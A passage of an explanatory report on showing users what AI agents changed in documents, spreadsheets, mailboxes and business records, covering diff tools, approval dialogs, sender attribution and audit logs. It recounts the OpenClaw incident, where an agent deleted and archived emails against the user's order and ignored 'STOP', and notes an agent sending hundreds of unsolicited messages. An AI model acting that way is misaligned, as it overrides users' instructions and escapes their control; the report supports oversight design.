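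The American Bar Association's 2024 opinion on AI lets lawyers check a tool's work less when they have had good experience with it. National Law Review's *American Bar Association and Mississippi Bar Are Giving Lawyers Flawed AI Guidance* (2026) objects that products change constantly, so last week's results are a weak guide to today's. The sudden severe losses in DELEGATE-52 support this objection.

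### Lessons for an agent's edits

People use a redline to decide what they can skip, so a plain comparison that marks every change protects them better than a well-written list of the changes that seemed important. A short list can even be misleading. In a hypothetical case on LexBlog, a senior lawyer skims an AI-generated credit agreement, sees that the comparison with an earlier deal shows few changes, as he expected, and approves it for circulation.

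As with tracked changes, a partial redline is usually worse than none, but only if the recipient expects changes. Hand's release had no marks, and it deceived the company because it looked like a document the company already knew. A user who asks an agent to revise clause 4 knows to check that clause but, like Dayton-Hudson's official, has no reason to expect changes in clause 9 or in another file in the same folder. An agent should therefore report every change it makes, including changes to files and sections outside the request.

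The person who sends a draft is responsible for it. In the invented Harbour Dental case, the agent dropped a condition from the payment clause and emailed the result in the manager's name. The customer will assume the manager made the change. If she later discovers the change and says nothing, she is in much the same position as the lawyer with the faulty redline. Bar rules don't apply to her, but the law of fraud does. Users therefore need to see the changes before the document goes out, and to compare it with the last version the other side saw. A comparison with the version the agent opened could miss changes from an earlier session.

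### Where the analogy fails

These rules mostly protect people from an adversary, whereas an agent acts for its user. An agent normally has nothing to gain from hiding a change, and most of the damage it does is accidental, so rules based on intention or knowledge do not help much. An agent that drops a condition while rewording a clause may never detect the error, so a duty that applies only once the error is discovered might never take effect. Software can compare the versions after every edit, whether or not the agent reports a problem.

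A lawyer may sometimes stay silent about the other side's mistake, but an agent that finds an error in its user's own draft should point it out. The lawyer's relationship with the client is a better model for the agent's relationship with its user. In both California scenarios, the seller's lawyer must tell the seller what happened because it is a significant development. In the interim draft, the committee added that a lawyer need not tell the client about merely correcting the other side's drafting error so that the contract matches what the client already agreed to.

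The other side in a negotiation needs every change marked because it can't trust its opponent to decide which ones matter, while a client mainly wants to hear about the important ones. An agent's user would like the same treatment as a client, but lawyers are trained and can lose their licences, and agents don't yet have a comparable record of judging what is important. For now, the user needs to see the important changes first and have easy access to the complete comparison.

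## How should changes to a spreadsheet be shown?

Most of the differences between two versions of a spreadsheet may be in cells that nobody edited, because formulas recalculate. This doesn't happen when software compares two drafts of a contract, where every mark corresponds to wording that somebody changed. If an agent changes a tax rate in a spreadsheet from 20% to 21%, the user has one decision to check but perhaps several hundred new numbers to look through.

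### Edited and recalculated cells

A display has to separate the cells an agent edited from those that only recalculated. Spreadsheet Compare, a Microsoft program that comes with some business editions of Office, does this with colours. In an example from Microsoft's *Basic tasks in Spreadsheet Compare*, someone replaces provisional fourth-quarter figures with final ones. The program marks the four new figures green because someone typed them, and most of the totals blue-green because only their results changed.

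Only one formula in the example was rewritten, to correct a total that left out the fourth quarter. The totals above and below it also changed in value, so a display of values alone would make them all look alike.

Excel also rewrites some formulas by itself. If a user deletes row 9, Excel turns =SUM(E6:E9) into =SUM(E6:E8). Microsoft's *Office 2013 Spreadsheet Compare* calls this a system-generated change and lists it separately from formulas that a person edited. *Excel 2013 Spreadsheet Inquire* (2014), a review of the software, notes that the comparison leaves such changes out unless the user ticks an option. This default is sensible because deleting one row can make Excel adjust formulas throughout the workbook. But the list of changes still has to include the deletion, because the total no longer covers whatever was in row 9. It should also include any formulas that a deletion broke,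 such as those that referred to a sheet the agent removed.

Recalculated cells shouldn't be hidden entirely. A change from 20% to 21% looks minor, and a user may recognise it as a mistake only after seeing that the year's profit has dropped by €30,000. It is probably best to list the edited cells and, under each one, the main results it changed.

### What Excel and Google Sheets record

The simplest display colours the changed cells. This shows where the changes are but not what the cells contained before, and if the agent uses ordinary cell fills, someone has to remove them later. An agent can also attach a comment to a cell, giving the old value and the reason for the change. This works for a few edits, but few people will open 500 comments, and a changed cell will have no comment if the agent didn't write one.

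Excel logs edits itself, so its Show Changes pane doesn't rely on the agent's account of its work. According to Microsoft's *Show changes made in a workbook*, the pane lists the latest edits first, with the person, time, location and previous value. The user can narrow the list to one sheet, range or cell. Recalculated cells don't appear. In an example from MrExcel's *Excel 2024* (2024), a user types a new value in cell B5, many other cells recalculate, and Excel logs only the change to B5.

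The pane now goes back 365 days, up from the 60 days given in an earlier version of Microsoft's help page. Bhat, the Excel manager who announced the feature, warned that a high volume of edits could shorten the history, which may matter if an agent makes thousands of edits in an afternoon. The workbook must be stored in OneDrive or SharePoint, Microsoft's online storage services, so a budget saved only on a laptop has no log.

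According to Microsoft's *Get help with Show Changes in Excel*, the pane does not list formatting changes, chart edits, operations on PivotTables (Excel's summary tables), filtering, or hiding cells. The pane can also omit the previous value if code or an add-in made the edit, and some agents work in Excel as add-ins. Uploading or replacing the file can empty the pane, and an agent that edits a workbook outside Excel will often have to do one or the other. The user can still open an earlier copy through version history, but then has to compare it with the current one to find the changes. For testers on Windows, the pane now groups Copilot's edits into summary cards, according to Microsoft's *What's New in Excel (November 2026)*.

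Google Sheets has a history for each cell, which Google (2019) introduced as a right-click option. It shows who last edited the cell directly, when, and the previous and current values, with arrows for stepping through other edits. This helps a user who already suspects a particular cell. A user who doesn't know which cells changed needs the version history of the whole file. That history used to display the entire sheet with the changed cells highlighted. Since September 2025, it has shown only the rows that contain changes unless the user asks for the rest, according to Google's *Understand changes more quickly with condensed version history in Sheets* (2025).

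Cell history may leave out format changes, added or deleted rows and columns, and changes made by formulas, according to Google's *Find what's changed in a file*. If an agent deletes a row of expenses, the total goes down, but the total's cell history may not show the change. Google also occasionally merges revisions, so an agent's edits could be in the same version as a colleague's.

### One lookup formula and one typed number

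Suppose a wholesaler asks an agent to fill in the prices in column D of a sheet of 501 order lines, using a sheet called "Prices". In every row, the agent enters a formula that looks up the price by the product code in column B. The code in row 318 contains a typo, so the lookup fails there, and the agent types 19.90 over the formula. That may be the right price today, but D318 will still show 19.90 after the wholesaler updates the price list in January and the other 500 prices change.

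If Excel highlights every changed cell, column D becomes one coloured strip and D318 looks like its neighbours. The condensed view in Sheets hides none of the order lines, since they have all changed. Spreadsheet Compare would give D318 a different colour from the formulas, but the user would have to scroll down to row 318 to see it. Show Changes might put the whole column on a single card, because Microsoft uses one card for edits made to a whole row or range at once. The user would then have to open the card and look through the entries.

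Grouping the formulas would help, but as text they are all different:

```
D2:  =VLOOKUP(B2, Prices!$A$2:$C$90, 3, FALSE)
D3:  =VLOOKUP(B3, Prices!$A$2:$C$90, 3, FALSE)
D4:  =VLOOKUP(B4, Prices!$A$2:$C$90, 3, FALSE)
```

Each formula looks up the row's product code in the first column of the price list and returns the entry from the third column. "FALSE" makes Excel accept only an exact match. The dollar signs keep the price list's position fixed, so only the reference to column B varies.

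Excel has a second notation, called R1C1, that can give a reference's position relative to the cell that contains the formula. Seen from D2, cell B2 is in the same row and two columns to the left, which R1C1 writes as RC[-2]. Seen from D3, cell B3 is in the same relative position. In this notation, all 500 formulas are identical:

```
=VLOOKUP(RC[-2], Prices!R2C1:R90C3, 3, FALSE)
```

*An approach for the automated risk assessment of structural differences between spreadsheets* (2009) uses this notation in DiffXL, a method for comparing versions of a spreadsheet. DiffXL records each block of cells with the same relative formula as one rectangle. For the price column, it would produce roughly this list:

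| First cell | Rows | Columns | Type | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D2 | 316 | 1 | Formula | The lookup |
| D318 | 1 | 1 | Value | |
| D319 | 184 | 1 | Formula | The lookup |

The typed number splits the column, so there are three rectangles. If the software then joins the two that have the same formula, the 501 highlights become two items:

- **D318:** the typed number 19.90, with no formula.
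- **D2 to D502, except D318 (500 cells):** the price of the product in column B, from the third column of "Prices".

The exception should come first because it is the one the user is more likely to need to act on.

If the column already had prices in it, the software should group the cells by their old contents as well as their new ones. For example, if the agent replaced 200 older formulas and 300 typed prices with the new lookup, the software should show these as two separate items, because the wholesaler may have typed the 300 prices after negotiating them with customers.

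### How similar do two formulas have to be?

In column C, =A1+B1, =A2+B2 and =SUM(A3:B3) all add the two cells to their left, but matching relative formulas exactly would put the third in a group of its own. *ExceLint* (2019), a paper on a tool for finding formula errors, instead compares formulas by their shape, which is the set of steps from a formula's own cell to the cells it uses. With columns first and leftward steps negative, the steps from C1 are (−2, 0) to A1 and (−1, 0) to B1. The formula in C3 uses cells in the same relative positions, so it has the same shape.

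To save time, the tool adds up the steps, which gives (−3, 0) for all three formulas. If C4 contained =A4+B3 by mistake, its sum would be (−3, −1), since B3 is also one row up. That is close to the neighbouring formulas' sums but not equal to them, and such near matches often indicate an error.

However, grouping formulas by shape alone could hide some of an agent's changes. The formula =A1-B1 uses the same two cells as =A1+B1, so if the agent turned an addition into a subtraction, the cell would stay in its old group. Exact matching would sometimes make the user check a harmless SUM, but it would put additions and subtractions in separate groups.

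Grouping cells by formula shows which cells are inconsistent, not which are wrong. If 500 formulas take prices from the third column of a price list, and that column contains last year's prices, all 500 are wrong in the same way and form one group. The user can notice the error only from the group's description, so the description should include the column's heading. Grouping by formula also doesn't help with typed data. An agent that corrects the spelling of 500 customer names makes 500 different edits, with no formula in common.

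### The PISTA studies

*Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues, 2026) tested an Excel agent that shows users the formula behind a set of changes. The study began with a simpler version, which eight people used for a 15-minute task about restocking a food warehouse. The agent stopped after each step, described it in plain language and highlighted every affected cell. Users could also correct a single step without starting again.

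The participants liked the steps but found the highlighting overwhelming. Four said the computed values hid the logic. They could click on a cell to see its formula, but this was impractical across a large range. Two suggested showing the formulas and the cells they depend on from the start. Five were reluctant to make corrections because they couldn't predict what else would change.

The researchers then built PISTA, which pauses when the agent changes data or formulas, or makes a decision that affects later steps. It combines smaller operations into one step, and a side panel shows an explanation of the step, its formula, and the cells it reads and fills. Users can ask questions, edit a step, or create a branch, an alternative sequence of steps that leaves the original intact. Before starting, PISTA lists choices the user may want to make, such as how to handle missing values.

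Sixteen people, aged 21 to 31, tried both PISTA and a baseline agent, on two financial tasks of five parts each. Twelve were graduate students and the others worked in financial analytics. The baseline made all its changes directly and then wrote a summary. The main results, as averages per session, were:

| Measure | PISTA | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Issues detected | 2.12 | 1.75 |
| Share of task parts completed correctly | 0.53 | 0.50 |
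| Depth of explanation | 4.38 | 2.94 |

The difference in issues detected is small, about 34 against 28 over 16 sessions, and the researchers report no significance test for it. The count also includes issues that the tool detected as well as those the participants noticed. The researchers did not plant the same errors in both conditions, so participants may have found more issues with PISTA only because there were more to find. They also did not measure how quickly anyone noticed an error.

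To measure depth of explanation, the researchers had participants describe what the agent had done and why, then counted relevant statements, such as mentions of a formula, a specific cell or a mistake. Participants made more of these statements with PISTA than with the other agent, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.015). This suggests that they understood more, but PISTA had also just shown them formulas and explanations they could repeat. They also rated the agent's changes as easier to identify with PISTA. However, they completed only about half of the task parts correctly with either agent.

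### The case for a semantic diff

Sabouri and colleagues argue that most displays use the wrong unit. Software highlights the changed cells, but users think about the operation that changed them and whether it was the one they wanted, so they have to work backwards from the cells to the operation. The researchers propose a semantic diff, which shows the operation, what it depends on and how far it extends. If one lookup drives 500 changes, the user sees one formula and an explanation. They think the idea would also work elsewhere, for example by showing changes to a document's argument instead of changes to individual characters.

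The argument is convincing for formulas, where the unit is exact and software can check which cells it covers. It is less convincing for documents, because two readers may disagree about the purpose of a rewritten paragraph, and a description of that purpose could easily leave out a changed number.

The experiment provides little evidence about the semantic diff itself. The baseline lacked every PISTA feature, so any improvement could have come from the pauses, the explanations, the branches or the list of choices. Only six of the 16 participants used the formula view, compared with 15 who used branching. Several participants said the list of choices helped them notice discrepancies they would otherwise have missed. The researchers also conclude that users need to take part while the agent works, and that better displays afterwards are not enough. But the baseline offered only a written summary,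 so they did not compare taking part with a good display of the finished changes.

Trust is another difficulty. One participant trusted PISTA more and therefore "didn't feel the need to be as thorough" in checking its work. Another also trusted it more but kept checking by hand. Sabouri and colleagues consider the added trust well founded because users had watched the agent work and could inspect each step. Yet the results were barely more accurate than the baseline's. If a clearer display makes people check less without making the spreadsheet more reliable, they could miss more errors.

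*Plans Work in Mysterious Ways* (Kumar, Dutta and colleagues, 2026) compared two Excel agents in a study with 24 people. One agent asked questions and proposed a plan before editing, and the other started work immediately. Participants preferred the agent that planned, but the researchers found no notable differences in the finished workbooks. Each plan had at most seven one-sentence steps and deliberately left out low-level details. A step such as "Fill in the prices from the price list" would have been accurate for the wholesaler's sheet but would not have revealed the typed number in D318.

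PISTA's formula view might not have revealed it either, because Sabouri and colleagues used a language model, Gemini 3.0 Flash, for that view as well as for the explanations. A model may describe the intended lookup and leave out the one cell where it did something else. Software that groups the formulas actually in the cells would find D318 even if the model left it out.

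## How can users see what an agent did in their mailbox and sent in their name?

Mistakes in a mailbox are harder to find and correct than a wrong number in a spreadsheet, which stays in its cell until somebody finds it. Gmail's "Undo" button works only during a sending delay of up to 30 seconds, and Outlook can recall a message only from people in the same organisation, so users soon lose the chance to take back most sent messages. If the agent archives or deletes an email, it disappears from the inbox, and the user will notice only if they remember it was there. The inbox looks the same in both cases, but an archived email stays in the account, while Gmail removes a deleted one from the trash after 30 days.

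Users have no earlier version of the mailbox to compare with the current one, so they need a list of the agent's actions. *Auditable Agents* (2026), a paper on how to record what agents do, distinguishes the coverage of such a list (whether the relevant actions appear in it) from its fidelity (whether each entry has enough detail to reconstruct what happened). The entry "archived 30 emails" covers all 30 actions but has low fidelity because it doesn't identify the emails.

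The missing detail is often the one that would reveal an error. As in a customer database, the agent may pick the wrong record and then repeat the mistake. In *EmailBench* (2026), a test of email agents on 206 scenarios, later steps can depend on what an earlier one found. If the agent looks up the wrong Anna, it may invite her to the meeting, send her the agenda and thank her afterwards, yet list entries such as "invited Anna" will still look right.

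### Whose name is on the message

*Internet Message Format* (Resnick, 2008), the technical standard for email, defines a "From" field for a message's author and a "Sender" field for whoever transmits it. If a secretary sends a message for a manager, the manager's address goes in "From" and the secretary's in "Sender". When the author and transmitter are the same, the standard advises leaving "Sender" out.

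An agent fits the secretary's role fairly well, but recipients may never learn of it. That depends on the account the agent uses:

| How the agent sends | What recipients see | Where the sent copy usually goes |
|---|---|---|
| Through the user's own account | The user's address | The user's Sent folder |
| From its own account, with "send as" permission | The user's address | The agent's Sent folder |
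| From its own account, with "send on behalf" permission | Both names | The agent's Sent folder |
| From an address of its own | The agent's address | The agent's Sent folder |

Claude's Gmail connection works in the first way, since the user links their own account. A message sent this way appears in the Sent folder among the messages the user wrote, and normally nothing distinguishes it from them.

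Microsoft's *Send Outlook messages from another user* describes two permissions for sending mail from someone else's account. With "send on behalf", the recipient's mail program shows that one account sent the message for another. With "send as", the message's "from" and "sender" fields are the same, so the recipient sees no sign of the second account. Users can grant "send on behalf" themselves, but only an administrator can grant "send as".

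Gmail's delegation feature offers a similar choice. Google's *Delegate & collaborate on email* tells users that a delegate's address appears on the messages the delegate sends, but its guide for administrators, *Let users delegate access to a Gmail account*, includes a setting that shows only the owner's address. Brown University gives its staff an example with both addresses, in which "sent by" and the delegate's address follow the account's own address. In a company, delegates must belong to the same organisation, so an agent would need its own account there.

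A separate address is the most open arrangement, because recipients know from the start that they are not writing to the user. But replies go to the "From" address unless the message specifies a different reply address, so they may land in a mailbox the user never opens. For a message like the Harbour Dental confirmation, "on behalf" is probably best, because the customer can see that the manager stands behind the message, and there will still be evidence in March that the agent sent it.

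### Where the sent copy ends up

Where the sent copy is saved varies more than the "usually" in the table suggests. According to Microsoft, a message that one account sends for another can be saved in the sending account's Sent folder, the named user's, both or neither. By default, the copy goes to the mailbox the program sends through. A developer can turn off saving, unless an administrator has set the named user's mailbox to keep copies regardless.

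Microsoft's *Automatically save sent items in delegator's mailbox in Exchange Online* describes a setting that gives managers a copy of what their assistants send. "Send as" and "send on behalf" have separate switches, so an organisation that turns on only one will miss messages of the other kind. michev.info's *No copy of the sent item is preserved* examines a case where someone had turned the setting on and expected copies in both mailboxes. When the assistant opened the manager's mailbox directly and sent a message from there, only the manager's Sent folder had a copy. The setting guarantees the manager's copy, but whether the assistant also gets one depends on how they send the message. According to Google, if someone uses a Google account through Outlook and sends a message on another person's behalf, it won't sync to that person's Sent Items folder.

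A user who finds nothing in the Sent folder can't conclude that the agent sent nothing, because the mail system may have filed the copy elsewhere. Exchange, Microsoft's mail system, has an audit log that records which account sent a message, which user it was sent as, and the subject line, but reading the log requires an administrator. A digest should build its list of sent messages from the agent's own send commands and keep the text of each one, so that it doesn't depend on finding the filed copy.

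### Drafts, confirmation and sending unseen

The safest design is for the agent to write a draft and leave the user to send it. Vargas (2026), in *Copilot in Outlook*, describes how Microsoft's assistant writes in the normal message window and revises the text there as the user answers its questions. The user reads the message where they would have written it, then presses Send. The drawback is that nothing goes out until they do, so a busy person may return to twenty drafts, some outdated by later messages.

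Copilot Cowork, Microsoft's agent for longer tasks across its Office programs, stops before it sends an email and asks the user to confirm in a dialog box. According to Microsoft's *Explore how Cowork works*, the dialog shows the full content and has buttons to send or cancel. Microsoft's *Get started with Cowork* tells users to check the recipients and the text, and adds, "You are responsible for actions Copilot takes on your behalf."

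Two shortcuts weaken this approval check, even for users who read what they approve. In an April 2026 preview of Cowork, Microsoft describes an "Approve All" button for several pending actions and a "Don't ask again" option that skips the dialog for similar actions in the same conversation. The instructions don't explain how similar an action has to be. Someone who chooses "Don't ask again" for a note to a colleague may not realise that the next email is going to a customer. A side panel lists the permissions the user has waived, which helps users who check it.

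Claude gained the ability to send from Gmail in August 2026. 9to5Google noted at the time that a reply could go out "sight-unseen", though Claude asked for approval by default. According to the current version of Anthropic's *Use Google Workspace connectors*, Claude asks before it sends, replies or forwards "outside Auto mode". In Auto mode, Claude can do these things without asking unless an automated check flags the action as risky or the organisation requires approval. Anthropic warns that the check can miss risky actions. On company plans, account owners decide whether members may turn off approval requests.

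Engadget's *Claude can help manage your email inbox* points out that if Claude sends an email without approval, the recipient may discover a mistake before the user does. Deletion is less of a worry because the commands listed in Anthropic's *Gmail* include moving messages to the trash but not deleting them permanently. The connector's documentation mentions links to the emails Claude used as sources, but not a list of sent or moved messages that users could review afterwards.

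Copilot's inbox triage lets users archive, delete, move, flag or categorise emails, among other things, with a one-sentence command. Microsoft states that a command affecting more than five emails brings up a card with Confirm and Cancel buttons, while smaller commands run immediately. The card lets users stop a command that matches far more emails than they intended. But the threshold depends only on the number of emails, so users must confirm pinning six but not deleting one from a customer. Someone who archives 30 emails in six commands of five would also never see the card.

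Asking first also works only if the user is there to answer. In April 2026, Microsoft added features that let Copilot triage email and reschedule conflicting meetings before a user asks, as Mitchell (2026) reports in *Microsoft adds agentic Copilot tools to Outlook inbox*. When an agent acts unprompted and doesn't ask for approval, the list of its actions may be the user's first chance to notice what it did.

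### The OpenClaw incident

In February 2026, Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, gave an open-source agent called OpenClaw access to her inbox. According to her posts, which Willison (2026) reproduces, she asked it to suggest what to archive or delete and added "don't action until I tell you to". This had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that the session exceeded the amount of text the model could process at once. OpenClaw then summarized the older part of the conversation, and the summary omitted her instruction.

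The agent started clearing out every email older than 15 February that was not on a list to keep. Screenshots show that Yue asked what it was doing at 6:00 pm and typed "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03, but it carried on. She could not stop it from her phone, so she ran to the computer hosting it and ended its processes.

Reports differ on how many emails were involved. Çıtak (2026), in *Meta head Summer Yue loses 200+ emails to rogue OpenClaw agent*, puts the number at over 200. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* gives it as "hundreds", and Gizmodo's *Meta Exec Learns the Hard Way* reports that Yue lost her entire inbox. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records only that the agent attempted to delete emails. The nearest thing to a first-hand figure is OpenClaw's own message, quoted in The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta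 exec, deletes emails without permission*, that it had "bulk-trashed and archived hundreds". This is the agent's rough description of its own work, and it doesn't separate trashed emails from archived ones, which had only left the inbox.

The same message does not quite fit the explanation, because in it OpenClaw wrote that it remembered the instruction and had violated it. But Yue had just repeated the instruction in her question, so the answer is poor evidence of whether it still had the instruction earlier. Yue was not certain of the full cause. Before the incident, she had removed every "be proactive" instruction she could find in the agent's settings, and she thought she might have missed one.

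OpenClaw was already printing its commands in the chat, and Yue saw them and objected within minutes, so a better display would not have saved the emails. She needed a stop control that worked from her phone whatever the model did, and a mail connection that blocked deletions until she had approved a list. Anthropic's *Clean up promotional emails* suggests a similar process in which Claude lists the emails it has found and the user decides which to delete. But the software that carries out the deletion has to enforce the approval rule, because compressing the conversation can remove the rule again if it exists only there.

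Users also have to know which control stops the agent. In Cowork, the immediate pause takes effect in the middle of a step, but any message typed while the agent is working goes into a queue, including the "stop" that a panicked user may well type first.

Once the agent had stopped, a good display could have listed every affected email, with the trashed ones separate from the archived ones and a button to restore them. That would have settled how many emails were affected and made the repair much quicker.

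### A digest of forty actions

Suppose the manager at the cleaning company tells her agent on 5 December to clear her inbox and answer anything urgent. It takes 40 actions: it sends 3 emails, archives 30, labels 6 and deletes 1. In order of time, the sent emails might be actions 7, 19 and 36, with the deletion at 23. In order of quantity, the archived newsletters would come first. A more useful digest would look like this:

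```
SENT: 3 (cannot be undone)

1. NEW RECIPIENT, OUTSIDE THE COMPANY
   To: Petra Lind, petra@lind-windows.example
   Subject: Re: Quote for window cleaning
   "Dear Ms Lind, thank you for your quote. We are happy
   to go ahead at €640 a visit from 11 January. Please send
   the agreement to this address. Kind regards, Marta Klein"

2. Existing customer: Harbour Dental, accounts department
   Subject: November invoice
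   Attachment: invoice-1183.pdf                      [Read]

3. Colleague: Jonas Weber
   Subject: Thursday's call moved to 15:00           [Read]

DELETED: 1 (in the trash until 4 January)
   From: City Purchasing Office
   Subject: Tender 114, questions due 11 December    [Restore]

ARCHIVED: 30                          [Return all to inbox]
   2 from people you write to, not yet answered:
     Ines Duarte, "Can you confirm Tuesday?"
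     Harbour Dental, "Keys for the side entrance"
   28 newsletters and notifications, 9 senders       [Show]

LABELLED: 6
   6 as "Invoices"                            [Show] [Undo]
```

The forty actions are now eight entries, ordered mainly by how hard each action is to reverse. The sent emails come first, then the deletion, which can be undone only for a limited time, and then the archiving and labelling, which the manager can undo at any time. If the agent had deleted the email permanently, that deletion would be at the top with the sent emails.

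Among the sent emails, those to new recipients come first, followed by those to existing contacts outside the company. Emails to colleagues come last, since a wrong message to a colleague is usually the easiest to put right. Software can identify new recipients by checking whether the manager has ever written to that address. An address one letter away from a real customer's, which could be a typing error or a fraud, would therefore also appear among the new recipients.

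The email to Petra Lind shows why the full text should be included. The manager wanted two more quotes before deciding, but the agent accepted Lind's. A line such as "Replied to Petra Lind about her quote" would be accurate but would leave out the acceptance. The full message takes about ten seconds to read.

Showing the full text only for new recipients is a compromise. This rule would have hidden the earlier Harbour Dental confirmation, with its shortened payment clause, behind a "Read" button because it went to an existing customer. A digest of three messages could show all those that left the company in full, while a digest of thirty could do so for the ones that mention an amount or a contract term and leave the rest a click away.

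Reversibility is also an imperfect guide to urgency. The agent took the tender notice for junk mail, and the trash will keep it until 4 January, but the deadline for questions is more than three weeks before that. The two unanswered emails are just as easy to restore as the newsletters, yet Ines Duarte may give Tuesday to someone else. That is why the digest takes them out of the group of thirty, and why it should show the subject line of anything the agent deletes. (A rule that forwards future mail needs an entry as well, because no folder shows it.)

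Timing matters most for the first item. If the digest arrives when the task ends, the manager can write to Ms Lind within minutes, but by the next morning Ms Lind may have booked a crew. Either way, the manager has to withdraw an acceptance, so there is a good case for having the agent wait for the manager's approval before it sends a first message to someone outside the company.

### Evidence from user studies

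There seems to be no published user study of mailbox digests like this one, so the case for the order rests on reasoning. The closest study is *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), in which participants reviewed step-by-step records of an agent's work on a computer. They missed small errors that had large effects, and the length of the records was one of their difficulties. The researchers then designed shorter summaries that gave an overview first and kept the details easy to reach. They also recommended drawing attention to choices the agent made that the instruction had left open. Accepting a quote as part of "anything urgent" is one such choice.

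*Understanding and Supporting Formal Email Exchange by Answering AI-Generated Questions* (2025) covers the stage before an email is sent. Its system reads an incoming email, asks the user questions about it and drafts a reply from the answers. The paper reports a controlled experiment with 12 people and a field study with 8. The system reduced users' sense of agency and control, even though they had supplied the answers themselves. This finding is about writing emails, so it can't show whether people would notice a bad email in a list of sent messages the next day.

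### Chat messages and calendar invitations

The same order works for workplace chat, but the recipient is often a channel, so the digest should give the channel's name, the number of members and whether any of them are from outside the organization. Most chat programs let users delete a message, but colleagues may already have read it. An agent can also send many more messages by chat than by email. The Daily Star, citing Bloomberg, reports that an engineer's OpenClaw agent sent over 500 unsolicited iMessages. A digest of that activity would need to put the number of different recipients at the top, since users are unlikely to read 500 entries to work out how many people were messaged.

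Calendar changes are easier to misread, because a change to the user's own calendar often sends a message to someone else. Declining an invitation normally notifies the organiser, and deleting a meeting usually sends a cancellation to everyone invited. Claude can do both. Copilot can accept or decline invitations under standing instructions, and Vargas suggests, among other uses, always declining meetings with "office hours" in the title. If an important customer sends an invitation with those words in the title, Copilot sends back a refusal, and the manager sees only a free afternoon. A digest should therefore list declined and cancelled meetings under "Sent", with the organiser and the time, rather than under calendar changes.

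## What do field histories in business records reveal about an agent's edits?

Unlike mailboxes, many business systems can log each change to their contents. A customer record has fields such as company name, payment term and account manager, and a personnel record has fields such as job title, working hours and pay. When someone changes a field that the system tracks, it adds an entry to the field history with the old value, the new value, the time and the account that made the change. In the invented Harbour Dental case, where the agent gave longer payment terms to the wrong company, the entry might look like this:

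| Record | Field | Old value | New value | Time | Account |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harbour Dental Supplies | Payment term | 15 days | 30 days | 3 December, 10:42 | Marta Klein |

The entry is exact, but it is in the field history for Harbour Dental Supplies, and the manager, Marta Klein, would check the history for Harbour Dental. The only clue there is a missing entry, which is easy to overlook.

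### What four systems keep

Whether the entry exists at all depends on the product and its settings. Salesforce, Microsoft's Dynamics 365 and HubSpot are customer databases, and Workday holds personnel records. Their standard histories differ a lot:

| | Salesforce | Dynamics 365 | HubSpot | Workday |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fields tracked | Up to 20 per type of record, which an administrator selects | Those with auditing switched on | All | All that users change |
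| How long entries last | 18 months on screen, 24 through other software | Forever, unless an administrator sets a limit | The last 45 values for contacts, 20 for companies and deals | Updates never overwrite old values |
| Deleted records | The history goes too | The log shows who deleted the record | The record goes to a recycling bin | After a purge, remaining data belongs to "Purged Person" |
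| Linked records | No history for totals calculated from them | Entries for adding or removing some kinds of link | A label on values recalculated because of them | Reports that combine a worker's job, pay and personal changes |

According to Salesforce's security guide, tracking starts only when an administrator selects a field. If nobody selected the payment term, the agent's edit leaves no entry. Salesforce's *Field Audit Trail* describes a paid extension that covers up to 200 fields per type of record and keeps entries until someone deletes them. This archive is accessible only through other software, so a sales manager can't open it from the customer's page. The archive keeps its copy when someone deletes the record, but by default it archives entries only after 18 months, so a recent edit may not be there yet.

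In Dynamics 365, an administrator has to switch auditing on for the whole environment, the table and the column. According to Microsoft's *Manage Dataverse auditing*, a central setting turns it on for common tables, including accounts, contacts, quotes and invoices. A few tables, such as the one for discounts, don't support auditing. Users need one special privilege to see a record's history and another to delete it.

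HubSpot limits the number of values it keeps, according to *Export property history*. If an agent updates a deal's "next step" field every working day, the field reaches its limit of 20 values in four weeks, and older values presumably drop out of the history. Workday's *Concept* page on auditing describes the most complete log of the four, which records the old value, new value, person and time for every change a user makes. But only members of an "Auditor" group can open that data, so an HR officer may have to ask someone else what the agent did.

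Some field histories don't keep the full text of long edits. If a field has more than 255 characters, Salesforce records only that someone edited it, without the old or new text. Dynamics 365 cuts long values off at about 5,000 characters. The help pages for HubSpot and Workday mention no such cut-off. Long text fields often contain special terms and call notes, and they are where a language model is most likely to rewrite more than the user asked.

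### Whose name is on the edit

The last column of the Harbour Dental entry contains "Marta Klein" because the agent worked through her account. With a different login, the same edit would look different:

| How the agent signs in | Account in the entry | What the reader can't tell |
|---|---|---|
| As the employee | Marta Klein | Whether she or the agent made the edit |
| Through a shared integration account | CRM integration | Who asked for it, and which connected program made it |
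| With its own account | Contracts agent | Who asked for it |
| With its own account, on an employee's behalf | Contracts agent, on behalf of Marta Klein | Neither is in doubt |

Salesforce's training material describes its Agentforce agents for employees as "logged in as the person they're helping". Agentforce Coworker, an assistant that can change up to 15 records on one command, also uses the current user's permissions, according to Salesforce's *Give Users Access to Create and Update Records with Agentforce Coworker*. The field history should therefore list these agents' edits under the employee's name, with nothing to separate them from what the employee typed. Agents that serve customers have a dedicated account, according to a reply to a user named Liza on Salesforce's community site, so their edits are easier to find.

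Edits by custom agents built with Microsoft's Copilot tools can appear under various names. Microsoft's *Power Apps* (2026) announced a preview, starting in May, that lets administrators give an agent its own user account in Dataverse, the database behind Dynamics 365. Microsoft (2026) states that the audit log then attributes changes to the agent. But in Copilot Studio, where such agents are built, makers can also connect an agent to other services with their own login. Microsoft warns that this can give users access to data they shouldn't have. It could also put the wrong name in the log, so an edit Marta Klein requested might appear under a colleague who built the agent months ago.

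HubSpot records a "source" for each change. HubSpot's *View a record's property history* says that for a change by a custom agent, the source includes the names of the agent and its creator. The creator may not be the person who gave the instruction. Under a rule in HubSpot's *Bugfix* notice for developers, a change by an outside agent that connects as an app has the source "Integration" and the app's identifier. HubSpot reserves the source "CRM UI" for manual edits and adds the user's name and email address. An agent that operates the website in the user's browser would probably get this source too, because it clicks the same buttons as a person.

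Workday has the clearest way of showing who made an edit. According to Workday's *Agent Security*, when an agent acts for an employee, the entry lists the agent as "By User" and the employee as "On Behalf Of User". If the agent runs on a schedule, the entry lists only the agent. Administrators can look up agents' activity, with both names, in a separate report.

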